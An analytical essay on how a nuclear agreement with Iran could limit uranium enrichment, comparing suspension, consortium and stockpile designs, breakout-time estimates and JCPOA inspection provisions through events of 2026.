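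No ownership agreement could stop Iran from expelling the foreigners from a consortium on its territory and keeping the centrifuges. Thomson and Forden called expropriation "feasible" but "not likely". Their design included self-destruct mechanisms in the Urenco cascades. They also argued that expropriation would mean seizing the property of powerful governments and revealing a race for the bomb before Iran had one, which would leave it open to attack.

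The size of their plant undermines the argument. They expected the Urenco machines to fuel 20 Iranian reactors with about half their output left over. By Holdren's figures, 20 large reactors need some 2.9 million SWU a year, enough for more than 500 implosion bombs. Even if the self-destruct mechanisms disabled 99% of that capacity, the surviving machines could enrich enough uranium for five or six bombs a year. The threat of attack is the better safeguard, but it would also protect against a wholly Iranian plant.

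Nephew and Clawson rightly advise American negotiators to assume that Iran might seize any centrifuges on its soil, whoever owns or operates them at first, and so to judge them by their number and quality. They add that Iran could take foreign staff hostage and use them as human shields. The presence of those staff would appeal to Iran's leaders because other governments would hesitate to bomb a plant full of their own citizens.

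They also doubt that the region needs another fuel producer, because its existing reactors have suppliers and most planned ones are far from completion. They think a consortium can save face without solving the problem. This perhaps undervalues saving face, which may be essential to a deal. Still, a consortium does not justify allowing Iran more centrifuges than an ordinary cap would.

### Enriching without a stockpile

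On 26 February 2026, Iran offered to pause enrichment and then enrich to 20% in up to 30 cascades of IR-6 centrifuges. The offer depended on keeping enriched gas from accumulating. Iran would turn the product into fuel instead of storing it as UF6, much as it had proposed in 2005. If Iran then wanted a bomb, it would have to start from natural uranium or convert the fuel back into gas, and inspectors could notice either.

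An Iranian official said the proposal affirmed enrichment as a "sovereign right" and included a "temporary freeze", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Iran Rejects 'Zero Uranium Enrichment' in Latest Round of Nuclear Talks*. The United States was asking for permanent zero enrichment, dismantlement and the transfer of Iran's stockpile, and offering only limited sanctions relief. Iran rejected all three demands.

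Davenport thought the offer was both too permissive and incomplete. The order of the steps was unclear, and officials familiar with the meeting told her that the negotiators had not discussed monitoring in detail. Iran has also often announced reactors it never built, so a programme sized to its plans could be much larger than its needs.

Goldston's estimate of the cascades' output supports her argument. It implies that 30 cascades could make about 700 kilograms of 20% uranium a year from natural uranium. If the line that turns gas into fuel broke down, or Iran staged a breakdown, Iran could therefore accumulate in about three months roughly as much 20% uranium gas as the 184 kilograms it held in June 2025. The promise not to accumulate gas would have been much more useful with one or two cascades than with 30.

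Iran's existing uranium was another gap. Araghchi said Iran had offered to dilute its 60% enriched uranium, but dilution increases the quantity. Mixing the 440.9 kilograms with natural uranium to reach 3.67% would produce almost nine tonnes, more than 40 times the stockpile the JCPOA allowed. Iran also had about six tonnes enriched to up to 5%. It would have had to convert all of this uranium to another form to leave no store of enriched gas, but Israel had destroyed its conversion plant in June 2025.

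Davenport criticizes Witkoff for dismissing the offer on weaker grounds. He focused on the 20% ceiling, which he correctly described as more than five times the JCPOA's, and said Iran had chosen it to "peel off two months from the enrichment cycle". She could not tell how he had arrived at two months. Witkoff also seems to have ignored Iran's promise not to accumulate gas, which would have made any breakout take longer.

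The number of cascades was a bigger problem than the purity, although he was right that uranium at 20% is much closer to weapons-grade than uranium at 3.67%. The number was also easier to negotiate, because Iran could have accepted fewer machines without giving up enrichment. Even Witkoff said the draft had interesting features. The two sides had arranged technical talks for 2 March, where experts could have tested whether Iran would reduce the number. Trump said on 27 February that he was "not happy" with the negotiations, and the attack began the next day. Davenport thinks Trump had probably already decided on war.

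### Leaving the right unmentioned

Diplomats can also write an agreement that neither recognises nor denies a right to enrich. The 2013 interim deal did this, so Rouhani and Kerry could make opposite claims about that right on the same day. The Islamabad memorandum of June 2026 did it again, committing the parties only to "discuss the issue of enrichment".

In 2026, the two sides deliberately put off the enrichment dispute. Iran's foreign ministry said in late May that they were not discussing nuclear details at that stage. Rubio wanted the Strait of Hormuz reopened first, followed by "very serious talks about enrichment". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 25 May that descriptions of the emerging deal did not mention the status of Iran's enrichment. Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026) later warned that the deal left "little runway"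 for settling the dispute.

Ambiguity worked better in the 2013 agreement than in the 2026 memorandum because it covered less. The 2013 agreement left open whether Iran had a legal right to enrich, but it required Iran to stop enriching above 5% and install no more centrifuges. The argument over the right could continue without affecting what happened at Natanz. The 2026 memorandum also left open whether Iran would enrich again, how much and when. It held Iran only to an undefined "status quo", so each government could begin the talks believing that the other had conceded. CFR reported that Iran's state news agency said Iran would not be willing to give up enrichment. Washington was still pressing for a 20-year halt.

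A final agreement can leave out a right to enrich if both sides agree, but it must specify whether centrifuges may run. By the autumn of 2026, neither side was satisfied with leaving the right unmentioned. An Iranian official had made its recognition a red line, and Washington wanted a written guarantee that Iran would never resume enrichment. In December, Araghchi described the memorandum as an "available basis", which suggests that Iran might still accept ambiguous wording, at least to restart negotiations.

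### How the designs compare

| Design | What Iran keeps | How easily Iran could reverse it | What Washington could tell its public | What Tehran could tell its public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspension of 10 to 20 years | Knowledge, and any centrifuges it does not have to destroy | Easily at first, less so as skills and equipment decay | Iran enriches nothing | Iran has paused and kept its right |
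| Consortium outside Iran | A shareholding, a fuel supply and perhaps centrifuge factories | Slowly, because Iran would need a new plant | No enrichment on Iranian soil | Iran co-owns an enrichment plant |
| Consortium inside Iran | A working plant with foreign staff | Quickly, if it seized the machines intact | Foreign partners help control the plant | Enrichment continues at home |
| No accumulated stockpile | A working plant, up to 30 cascades in Iran's offer | Quickly, by storing the gas instead of converting it | Iran has no store of gas ready for a bomb | Iran makes fuel for its own reactors |
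| Silence about the right | Whatever the practical limits allow | Depends on those limits; easily under the 2026 memorandum | Iran has won no right to enrich | Iran has accepted no ban |

The suspension came closest to agreement because negotiators could compromise on its length, whereas a plant had to be either inside Iran or outside it. It also suits American politics, since Trump could say that Iran had stopped enriching, which no president could say under the JCPOA. Its weakness is what could happen when it ends. A small plant that immediately turned its product into fuel, with a few cascades tied to reactors already in operation, would then be safer than a limit on purity alone, such as the 3.67% in the May draft.

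## How much warning a capped programme gives

A cap leaves Iran with centrifuges it could use to make a bomb, so supporters of a cap rely on other governments noticing a breach and stopping it before Iran has enough weapons-grade uranium. In the JCPOA talks, American negotiators had instructions to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce that uranium, from weeks to a year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), by a former American nuclear security official. Supporters and opponents of the deal still disagree about whether it achieved a year and whether a year was enough.

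### The arithmetic behind the year

Breakout time depends on the total output of the centrifuges, the purity of the uranium the country starts with, and how much of that uranium it has. Defense One compares these to sliders. Breakout time falls if all three go up, but negotiators can keep it steady, for example by allowing a larger stockpile and fewer centrifuges.

A rough estimate needs one formula:

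Breakout time in years = (SWU needed for one bomb − SWU already in the stockpile) ÷ SWU the centrifuges deliver in a year

Under the JCPOA's cap of 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, Iran would need about 13 months to enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb. Most of the figures behind this estimate come from *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, which Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, wrote for the Washington Institute in 2015, before the deal was complete. Enriching one bomb's worth from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU). Iran's IR-1s had been delivering 0.75 to 1 SWU a year each. At 0.9 SWU each, 5,060 machines would deliver about 4,550 SWU a year.

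The permitted stockpile shortens this time. Its 300 kilograms of UF6 contained about 203 kilograms of uranium. Matthew Sharp calculates in strategicsimplicity's *Coming Up Short* that enriching natural uranium to 3.67% takes about 4.7 SWU per kilogram. So the stockpile would have given Iran a head start of about 950 SWU, and the remaining 4,050 SWU would have taken a little under 11 months. The official estimate of about a year falls between the results with and without the stockpile.

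A real breakout would not follow this calculation exactly. Iran would lose time rearranging its machines, and some would break, but it could also bring centrifuges out of storage. Assuming Iran steadily reinstalled IR-1s, Sharp estimates about nine months of enrichment, or closer to a year including the time spent rearranging machines. Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, made the same assumption in a more elaborate model, based partly on computer simulations, and got 12.4 months. David Albright heads the Institute for Science and International Security and was a prominent critic of the JCPOA, so his agreement is good evidence that the official figure was not a political invention.

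### What a purity limit does by itself

A cap on purity affects breakout time mainly by limiting how enriched a country's stockpile is. A limit of 3% or 5% adds little warning if Iran has enough centrifuges to go from natural uranium to weapons-grade in a few weeks. Public debate about a cap usually focuses on purity because percentages are easy to understand and compare.

Most of the breakout time gained under the deals of 2013 and 2015 came from the JCPOA's cuts in centrifuges and stockpile. In late 2013 Iran had installed more than 18,000 IR-1s and held about 200 kilograms of UF6 at 20%. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) puts Iran's breakout time then at two to three months, while Albright and Burkhard cite a worst-case estimate of 1 to 1.6 months. The interim deal eliminated the 20% gas but left the machines in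 place. By their institute's estimates, this lengthened breakout time by only three or four weeks, to about two months. The JCPOA then lowered the purity limit slightly, from 5% to 3.67%, and made deep cuts in the number of machines and the stockpile.

The 3.67% figure had no special significance for breakout. Richard Nephew, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, called it "a convenient figure" because power reactors typically use fuel of about that purity. He estimated that if Iran kept to 3.67% and about 5,000 centrifuges but quadrupled its stockpile to 1,200 kilograms of uranium, its breakout time would fall by about half, to five or six months, perhaps less.

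By mid-2025 all three quantities had changed in ways that shortened the warning time. Iran had its stock of 60% uranium and, by Holdren's estimate, 60,000 to 100,000 SWU of yearly capacity. In May the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that Iran would "probably" need less than a week to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service. Goldston calculates that enriching the whole 60% stockpile to 90%, enough for nine bombs, would have taken 564 SWU. That is about 63 SWU a bomb, compared with some 4,050 when starting from the stockpile the JCPOA allowed.

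Suppose instead that Iran had kept all those centrifuges but held no enriched uranium, and had promised never to enrich above 3%, a stricter limit than the JCPOA's. By the simple formula, it could still have produced one bomb's worth from natural uranium in 18 to 30 days, and sooner if it had stockpiled any 3% material. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* similarly calculated that, with a 300-kilogram stockpile, Iran would need about 13 times the JCPOA's centrifuge capacity to cut the breakout time from a year to four weeks. That capacity, about 59,000 SWU a year, was hypothetical at the time but is close to Holdren's lower estimate of what Iran had by 2025.

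In February 2026, Iran offered to enrich uranium to no more than 20% in a large plant and promised not to store the enriched gas. If Goldston's estimate of their output is right, the plant's 30 IR-6 cascades could have produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb, starting from natural uranium, in a little over two months. Faucon, Ward and Holliday (2026), in *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence*, reported that Iran had also suggested enriching to only 1.5%. With the same machines and no stored gas, that lower limit would not have given any more warning.

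| Case | Centrifuge capacity | Most enriched stock | Time to one bomb's worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2013 | More than 18,000 IR-1s installed | About 200 kg at 20% | 1 to 3 months |
| JCPOA limits in 2016 | About 4,550 SWU a year | 300 kg at 3.67% | About 12 months officially |
| Mid-2025 | 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year | 440.9 kg at up to 60% | Less than a week |
| Iran's offer, February 2026 | About 27,400 SWU a year | None, if Iran kept its promise | Just over 2 months |
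| 3% limit with the machines of 2025 | 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year | None | 18 to 30 days |

The times in the last two rows come from the simple formula and leave out the delay in rearranging centrifuges. Even so, Iran's 20% offer would have given at least twice as much warning as the 3% limit, because it involved fewer centrifuges.

IANS's *US claims Iran pushed five times nuclear enrichment* quotes American officials criticising the offer for allowing "roughly five times" the JCPOA's enrichment capacity. A similar remark by an official in The Times of Israel's *Iranians 'twisted themselves into pretzels' on enrichment* could refer to purity. The ratio is about right for both, but the larger capacity was the more serious problem as long as Iran stored no gas.

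If Iran broke its promise not to keep 20% gas and accumulated enough for a bomb, the 30 cascades could finish enriching it in about a week. The difference may explain the two months that Witkoff accused Iran of trying to "peel off", but it applies only if Iran breaks that promise.

In October, Vance demanded a "meaningful" reduction in capacity, which is at least the right quantity to limit. To ensure a year's warning if Iran started from natural uranium, its capacity would have to be no more than about 5,000 SWU a year, 92% to 95% below the level before the strikes. Five IR-6 cascades would come close to that limit, and Iran had asked for 30.

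### What the number leaves out

Breakout time measures only how long it would take to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. When the JCPOA talks ended, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would need about a year for the remaining steps towards a weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. Iran could have taken those steps while it was producing the uranium, so its total time to a bomb was also about a year, not two.

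By 2025, likewise, building a weapon had come to take longer than enriching the uranium for it, so a breakout time of under a week did not mean Iran could have a bomb within a week. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that building a weapon would take "several months". A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 put it at about two years. Iran's total time to a weapon therefore fell much less after 2016 than its breakout time did. Trump blurred the distinction between the two on 4 March 2026, when he claimed that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks if the United States had not attacked. Davenport notes that statements by the IAEA and American intelligence contradicted him.

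Outside governments may not be able to use this extra time. Albright and Burkhard argue that Iran would probably build a weapon at secret sites and might go undetected until it tested a device. They conclude that the practical strategy is to keep Iran from accumulating the material. Ariel Levite, a former senior official at Israel's atomic energy commission, is more hopeful. In *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?* (2021), he thinks that monitoring Iran's promise to avoid weapons-related work could add more than a year of warning. The JCPOA contained that promise, but nobody monitored it. Doing so would require much more Iranian cooperation than counting centrifuges does, so the extra year is far less certain than the warning gained by limiting machines.

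The standard estimate also assumes that Iran wants only one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* considers this very unlikely, since Iran would be relying on a single untested weapon. Before 2003, Iran planned to begin with five, according to documents that Israel took from Tehran. With the centrifuges and stockpile the JCPOA allowed, Iran would have needed more than five years to enrich enough uranium for five bombs by the simple formula, unless it installed more centrifuges. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimated that Iran might do this in about a week. The one-bomb measure thus understated both how much the JCPOA restrained Iran and how much that restraint had weakened by 2025.

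Some of the warning time passes before other governments know a breakout has begun. In his Washington Institute paper, Heinonen estimated that the IAEA would detect an open breach within about two weeks, and that its board would need another week or two to act. If Iran tried to hide the breach, inspectors might have to rely on environmental samples. The first results would take at least two months, and checking them would take at least one more. On the terms then under discussion, he thought this could leave only three or four months to respond. The JCPOA later gave inspectors faster ways to monitor declared plants, so his estimate for a hidden breach is a better guide to a weakly inspected cap than to that agreement.

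A breakout estimate for declared plants gives no warning of enrichment at secret sites. Albright (2014) thought this a smaller problem before the JCPOA. In testimony to Congress that November, he said Iran was unlikely to rely entirely on secret sites, because it had lost Russian sympathy and become easier to sanction when Fordow was exposed in 2009. The 2025 strikes weakened that argument, because Iran no longer has a known working plant to break out from and has learned that its enemies will bomb the plants they know about. Iran Watch concludes that any future enrichment for weapons is more likely than ever to be secret.

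A declared plant could also supply a hidden one with low-enriched uranium. Albright and Burkhard estimated that a secret plant about the size of Fordow, with better centrifuges than the IR-1, could further enrich enough of this uranium for a bomb in about three months. This is one of the better arguments for zero enrichment, although a stockpile limit largely addresses it. The JCPOA allowed 300 kilograms, about a quarter of what such a plant would need for one bomb.

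### Whether a year was the right target

Critics disputed the one-year estimate before the negotiations ended. According to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), the Obama administration had first proposed a limit of 1,500 IR-1s, which by the simple formula would have given at least three years' warning. By February 2015 it was reportedly willing to accept between 4,000 and 6,500. FPRI also doubted that the administration was seeking inspections strong enough to establish that Iran had no large stock of undeclared centrifuges. Such a stock would have invalidated the one-year estimate.

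Heinonen's objection was narrower. Press reports at the time of his paper suggested that Iran would keep 6,500 centrifuges. He calculated that with those and 500 kilograms of low-enriched UF6, Iran's breakout time would be seven to eight months, and he asked what assumptions Washington had used. The final terms allowed fewer centrifuges and less uranium. If each IR-1 delivers 1 SWU a year, as Heinonen assumed, breakout under those terms would take between nine and a half months and a year, so the negotiators closed much of the gap he had identified.

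Albright's main objection still applied to the final terms. Under the JCPOA, Iran stored about 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges, each several times as productive as an IR-1. The US Department of Energy assumed that Iran would reinstall only IR-1s in a breakout. Albright and Burkhard calculate that if Iran also reinstalled the IR-2ms, the breakout time would fall from 12.4 months to seven or eight. Their argument is stronger, since a government racing for a bomb would probably use its best machines. Iran did reinstall a cascade of IR-2ms in 2019, soon after it began breaching the deal, though it was then increasing pressure in stages rather than racing for a bomb.

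The JCPOA therefore probably gave somewhat less than a year of real warning. This was not a serious defect, because no technical fact makes twelve months a threshold. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that breakout time had helped to structure the talks and sell the deal politically, and had become "an important political yardstick". Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, said the year was meant to allow time for an international response.

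Whether a year's warning would have been enough depends on the response. Levite thinks a year leaves enough time for diplomacy, which is much less likely to succeed in three months. Experience with Iran suggests that sanctions alone would need longer than a year. The Security Council first imposed them in December 2006, and Iran did not accept limits on enrichment until November 2013. The E3 took only a month to restore sanctions through snapback in 2025, but sanctions can still take a long time to work after they are restored. Military force needs much less time; the air campaign of June 2025 lasted 12 days. A year's warning is therefore most useful to governments prepared to use force, or able to threaten it convincingly while they negotiate.

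Another objection, from the Arms Control Association, is that breakout time measures what a country could do, not what it intends. By mid-2020 Iran's breakout time had fallen to between three and six months, but the State Department judged that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. The association also warned that governments might use a short breakout time to justify a military strike. Five years later, Israel and the United States attacked Iran on the grounds that it was getting too close to a bomb. Still, governments that doubt they can read Iran's intentions have good reason to watch its capacity, which they can measure more reliably if inspectors have access.

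### How better centrifuges shortened the warning

The JCPOA's one-year breakout time would not have lasted even if everyone had kept to the deal. In 2016 the Associated Press obtained Iran's plan for introducing advanced centrifuges after the first decade. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) used the plan to estimate that breakout time would fall to four months by the deal's thirteenth year. The Arms Control Association, however, had said that limits on advanced machines in years 11 to 13 would keep Iran's overall enrichment capacity the same. The institute's estimate is more persuasive because its analysts had seen the plan.

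Iran gained this experience early, after the American withdrawal. According to the Quincy Institute, which still supported reviving the JCPOA, a revived deal would have given a breakout time of six to nine months. By June 2025 Iran's best centrifuges were about six times as efficient as those it had in 2015, and it had learned to install them much faster, according to Sharp and Nate Swanson's Foreign Affairs article, *Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?* (2026). Sharp estimates in a blog post that if Iran returned to the JCPOA's limits today, its breakout time would be four to five months. Iran could begin with the same old machines and small stockpile as in 2016, but new centrifuges would soon do most of the enrichment.

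A cap on operating machines therefore protects less than it used to, because more of the danger comes from machines Iran has not yet installed. The Washington Institute would prohibit Iran from producing, operating or storing advanced centrifuges, and would dismantle the factories that make them. In 2021 Levite proposed a milder measure: storing the advanced machines and the equipment for making them in a third country until 2031. Either measure could accompany a small plant using IR-1s, so dealing with advanced centrifuges does not by itself require a ban on all enrichment.

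### The warning that zero gives

In his strategicsimplicity post, Sharp estimates that even if a ban left Iran with no installed centrifuges and no enriched uranium, it could produce a bomb's worth of material in six to seven months. That is only about two months more warning than the JCPOA's limits would give today, and roughly half of what they gave in 2016. Negotiators could not lengthen it by lowering the limits further, because the estimate already assumes that Iran starts from zero.

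Sharp calls his calculation crude, and it depends heavily on the assumption that Iran has centrifuges ready to install and can install them as quickly as it did in 2025. If the strikes or a later agreement had destroyed its spare machines and most of its factories, rebuilding would take longer. Supporters of zero enrichment expect Iran's skills to fade during a ban, so they can also argue that the ban would give more warning the longer it lasted.

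Published estimates of how fast Iran could recover from the strikes vary widely. In 2025 Iran Watch calculated that once Iran had set up a secret plant, it could produce enough uranium for a small arsenal in less than a month if it had recovered most of its enriched stockpile and some centrifuges. If it had recovered little or nothing, the work could take several years. FDD's *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress* says the strikes have at least temporarily removed the threat of a near-term breakout. This is probably true of the known plants, but the faster recovery remains possible because inspectors have not established what survived.

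This range is much wider than the two-month difference Sharp estimates between a ban and a JCPOA-sized cap. The fate of the 60% uranium and the spare centrifuges affects warning time more than whether Iran may run a small plant. If Iran diluted that uranium and gave up its advanced centrifuges, it could operate a few old ones and still be further from a bomb than under a ban that left both in place. A ban that also removed both would give the longest warning.

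Negotiators do not know how many centrifuges they would need to find. Iran stopped letting the IAEA monitor centrifuge production in early 2021. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran then made just 10% more advanced centrifuges than it installed at declared sites, it had more than 1,300 in reserve by the June 2025 strikes.

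## Whether none is easier to verify than a little

Each camp says its own policy would make it easier for inspectors to find any hidden centrifuges. Supporters of zero enrichment argue that a ban makes evidence simple to interpret, because any centrifuge enriching uranium is a violation. Supporters of a cap reply that inspectors must first get the evidence, and that a small permitted plant would help them do so. Inspectors could visit the plant daily, track the materials and parts that supply it, and build up a record that makes hidden work easier to notice.

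An incident in early 2023 supports both claims. Inspectors found particles of uranium enriched to nearly 84% at cascades that Iran had declared were enriching to no more than 60%, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2023). Iran blamed unintended fluctuations. Grossi said his inspectors would be able to tell whether this was a single occurrence or "a more dedicated effort". The inspectors found the particles because they could take samples inside a working plant, but Iran's innocent explanation was possible only because it was already enriching there openly. Under a ban, the same particles would have been clear evidence of a violation, but only if inspectors still had the access to collect them.

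### What the JCPOA let inspectors check

*Annex I*, the JCPOA's nuclear annex as published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists what Iran had to open to inspection, for periods starting in January 2016.

| Subject | What the JCPOA provided | Period | Under a ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Monitoring of all concentrate, mined or bought, until it reached a conversion plant | 25 years | Still needed while Iran has mines |
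| Centrifuge rotors and bellows | A numbered inventory, and monitoring of the equipment that makes them | 20 years | Still needed |
| Stored centrifuges | Continuous monitoring | 15 years | Needed until Iran destroys them |
| Enrichment plants | Online enrichment monitors, electronic seals and daily access | 15 years, or longer for some monitors | Needed only to confirm that the plants stay shut |
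| Enriched uranium | Accounting against the 300-kilogram limit | 15 years | Needed until the stock is gone, then only for imported fuel |
| Undeclared sites | A procedure for gaining access within 24 days | No end date given | Still needed |

A secret programme would first need uranium. By Holdren's figures, a bomb containing 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium takes almost six tonnes of natural uranium, so Iran would have had to divert tonnes of ore concentrate or try to buy uranium abroad. Nephew, in *How the Iran Deal Prevents a Covert Nuclear Weapons Program*, notes that the Security Council prohibited such imports in 2006. Over the next nine years, nobody verified a transfer of uranium to Iran except fuel for Bushehr. Checks on Iran's uranium supply would still be necessary under a ban on enrichment, because Iran would still have its mines. The checks would become simpler only if Iran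 also closed the mines and gave up conversion.

The next stage is making centrifuges. The JCPOA concentrated on two parts that are hard to make: rotor tubes, the spinning cylinders, and bellows, the flexible joints that connect the sections of a longer rotor. Iran had to list every rotor tube and bellows it had, including those inside existing machines, and let inspectors count and number them. It also had to declare the specialised equipment used to make them and allow continuous monitoring of that equipment. This partly answers Ruhe's complaint that the deal took no inventory of Iran's centrifuges, although the count began with Iran's own declaration.

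A ban would need the same inventory, since nobody can confirm that Iran has destroyed all its rotors without knowing how many it made. After that, inspectors' work would be easier than under a cap. Under the JCPOA, Iran could replace each broken centrifuge with a stored one of the same type, and the IAEA had to confirm every failure before Iran removed the machine. If the stock of spare IR-1s fell to 500, Iran could start making more. Inspectors therefore had to distinguish permitted replacements from extra machines. If a ban also covered manufacturing, any new rotor would be a violation.

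Nephew, a former member of the American negotiating team, makes the fullest case that these measures would expose a hidden programme. Iran could not secretly take uranium, rotors or stored centrifuges from the monitored supply, so it would need a separate source of uranium, a second conversion plant, a second centrifuge industry and somewhere to run the machines. Each would give foreign intelligence services another chance to detect the programme.

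This is a good argument for monitoring the whole supply chain, but inspectors could watch mines and workshops just as closely if all of Iran's centrifuges were idle. It favours a cap only if Iran would refuse such monitoring unless it were allowed to enrich, as supporters of a cap believe.

### Inside the plants

Inspectors gain the most from a cap, compared with a ban, at enrichment plants. The online monitors measured the purity of the gas while the plant was running, and electronic seals reported their status to inspectors. Iran agreed to raise the number of inspectors it accepted to between 130 and 150, and to give them long-term visas and working space. Under a ban, the IAEA would need only a few cameras and seals and an occasional visit to a closed hall.

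These inspections mainly protect against misuse of the plant itself, a danger that would not exist without the plant. They help less directly with hidden sites. Nephew argues that knowing Iran's legitimate activities well helps intelligence analysts recognise illicit ones, such as an order for centrifuge parts outside the approved purchasing channel. A ban would make such orders easier to recognise as illicit, because no order for centrifuge parts could be legitimate.

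A cap also requires inspectors to judge what a permitted activity is for. In a critique of the April 2015 outline of the deal, JINSA pointed out that Iran could improve its centrifuges by running them on gases other than uranium hexafluoride, and that inspectors would need to detect this. The final text only partly answered the objection. It barred nuclear material from Fordow and limited the isotope work there to 348 centrifuges, but it still let those machines spin. A ban on enriching uranium would not remove the problem unless it also covered all centrifuges.

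Stockpile accounting gives supporters of zero a better argument. Heinonen (2014) told Congress that keeping the stock very low would be "impossible in practice". A running plant keeps producing enriched uranium, and any delay in turning it into fuel adds to the stock. Iran would have to act almost monthly to stay under a limit, and a breach could come suddenly. He added that stocks had already grown under the interim deal because of logistical and operational difficulties.

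He was too pessimistic about the quantity. The JCPOA required Iran to dilute or sell anything above 300 kilograms, and Iran kept to the limit until July 2019, when it deliberately exceeded it. But the accounting was complicated, because fuel made in Iran did not count towards the 300 kilograms if a technical group agreed that Iran could not readily turn it back into gas. The parties therefore had to negotiate what "readily" meant. Under a ban, the stock could only shrink. Once it was gone, any enriched gas would be evidence of a violation.

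### Places Iran has not declared

If Iran cheated, it would probably avoid the plants that inspectors visit. The Bipartisan Policy Center therefore thought the JCPOA's inspection terms should be judged by the power they gave inspectors to find and enter hidden sites. Some experts had wanted inspectors to be able to go anywhere, with no way for Iran to delay them. The negotiators settled on a timetable instead. If the IAEA suspected undeclared work somewhere, it first had to ask Iran for an explanation. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it could request access. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to reach an arrangement, a commission of the deal's parties then had 7 days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had 3 days to comply.

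A decision needed the votes of only five of the commission's eight members, so the United States, the E3 and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China. The whole process could last longer than 24 days, because the 24 days began only when the IAEA asked for access, and its earlier request for an explanation had no deadline.

Critics thought 24 days would let Iran destroy the evidence. Heinonen cited the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had secretly tested centrifuges. He said Iran had renovated the building two weeks after the IAEA asked to visit in 2003, installing new floors, walls and air-handling systems. Nephew replied that Iran had much longer. An exile group identified the site in February 2003, and Iran did not let inspectors take samples until August. Despite six months of alterations, they found traces of enriched uranium.

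Nephew's answer is convincing for places where Iran has handled uranium, but much less so for a workshop that makes rotors or a laboratory that tests explosives, where there may be no uranium to find. Iran can also remove an entire site. At Lavisan, which came under suspicion in 2004, it demolished the buildings and took away about three feet of topsoil. Satellites recorded the demolition, so other governments could see that Iran had something to hide, but inspectors had little left to examine.

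Zero enrichment would not make evidence from a hidden site easier to interpret. The JCPOA confined all enrichment to Natanz and specified where Iran could install centrifuges, so a secret centrifuge hall would have violated it as clearly as it would violate a total ban. A ban's simplicity helps mainly at known plants, which supporters of zero enrichment would close anyway.

Under either policy, inspectors would have trouble finding a hidden site on their own. The Washington Institute notes that Iran is about three times the size of France, and that even the Additional Protocol gives the IAEA limited means of detecting secret enrichment. Air, soil and water sampling over a wide area can detect a small plant only from a limited distance. The institute also warns that visiting the wrong place can do harm. Iran has presented visits that found nothing as clearing it of suspicion, although the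 inspectors had refused to use satellite positioning equipment that would have confirmed they were at the sites they had asked to see.

### Natanz, Fordow and the years of full inspection

Iran built both of its main enrichment plants in secret while under ordinary safeguards. When an exile group revealed Natanz in August 2002, the IAEA was already inspecting Iran's declared sites, but the old 180-day notice rule did not yet require Iran to declare the new plant. Inspectors could have done everything the rules allowed and still not known about Natanz.

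Fordow is a better test of the two claims. The Security Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran suspend all enrichment, so every centrifuge Iran ran was already a violation. Inspectors were visiting Natanz regularly. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Verification in Iran*, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, reported in late May 2008 that the plants there had been operating as declared. He was right about Natanz, but the inspectors did not know about Fordow, which Iran had been building since at least 2007, as Albright (2014) told the Senate. Western intelligence services found the plant, and the American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009.

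A simple rule and regular visits to the declared plant were therefore not enough. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006, and inspectors were not counting its centrifuge rotors. If Fordow's centrifuges came from the same workshops as those at Natanz, a numbered inventory would have given inspectors a chance to notice that some were missing.

Nephew is encouraged that the United States and its partners detected Natanz, Fordow and the Arak reactor before Iran had finished them, without most of the access the JCPOA later provided. This record is impressive, but it would not include any site that went undetected.

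Between 2016 and 2018, the full inspection system worked alongside a permitted enrichment programme. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits, and no government has since published evidence of secret enrichment in those years. The system may have deterred Iran, or Iran may not have wanted to cheat while it was receiving sanctions relief.

They did not uncover Iran's earlier secrets. Ruhe (2026) reports in *A New Baseline to Prevent a Nuclear Iran* that inspectors found traces of processed uranium at undeclared sites in 2019 and 2020 by following leads from the weapons documents that Israeli agents took in 2018. The finds support Nephew's point that traces persist, but they also show how much the IAEA depended on a tip from a foreign intelligence service. Ruhe also objects that from early 2016 the agency's reports left out key data on centrifuges, stockpiles and research.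 The omissions made it harder for outsiders to check the agency's conclusions, but inspectors may still have had the data.

Iran shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops from February 2021, and in 2024 inspectors at Fordow watched trucks deliver advanced IR-6 centrifuges without knowing where the machines had come from, according to Reuters' *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025).

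### What inspectors can see since June 2025

The IAEA stopped inspecting when Israel attacked in June 2025 and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran later let some of them back, and in November the IAEA (2025) reported that they had inspected many of the undamaged facilities. On 20 November the agency's board passed a resolution asking for a full account of Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran responded by cancelling the inspection agreement it had signed in September. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran had never taken any steps to carry out that agreement. The attack of February 2026 halted inspections again.

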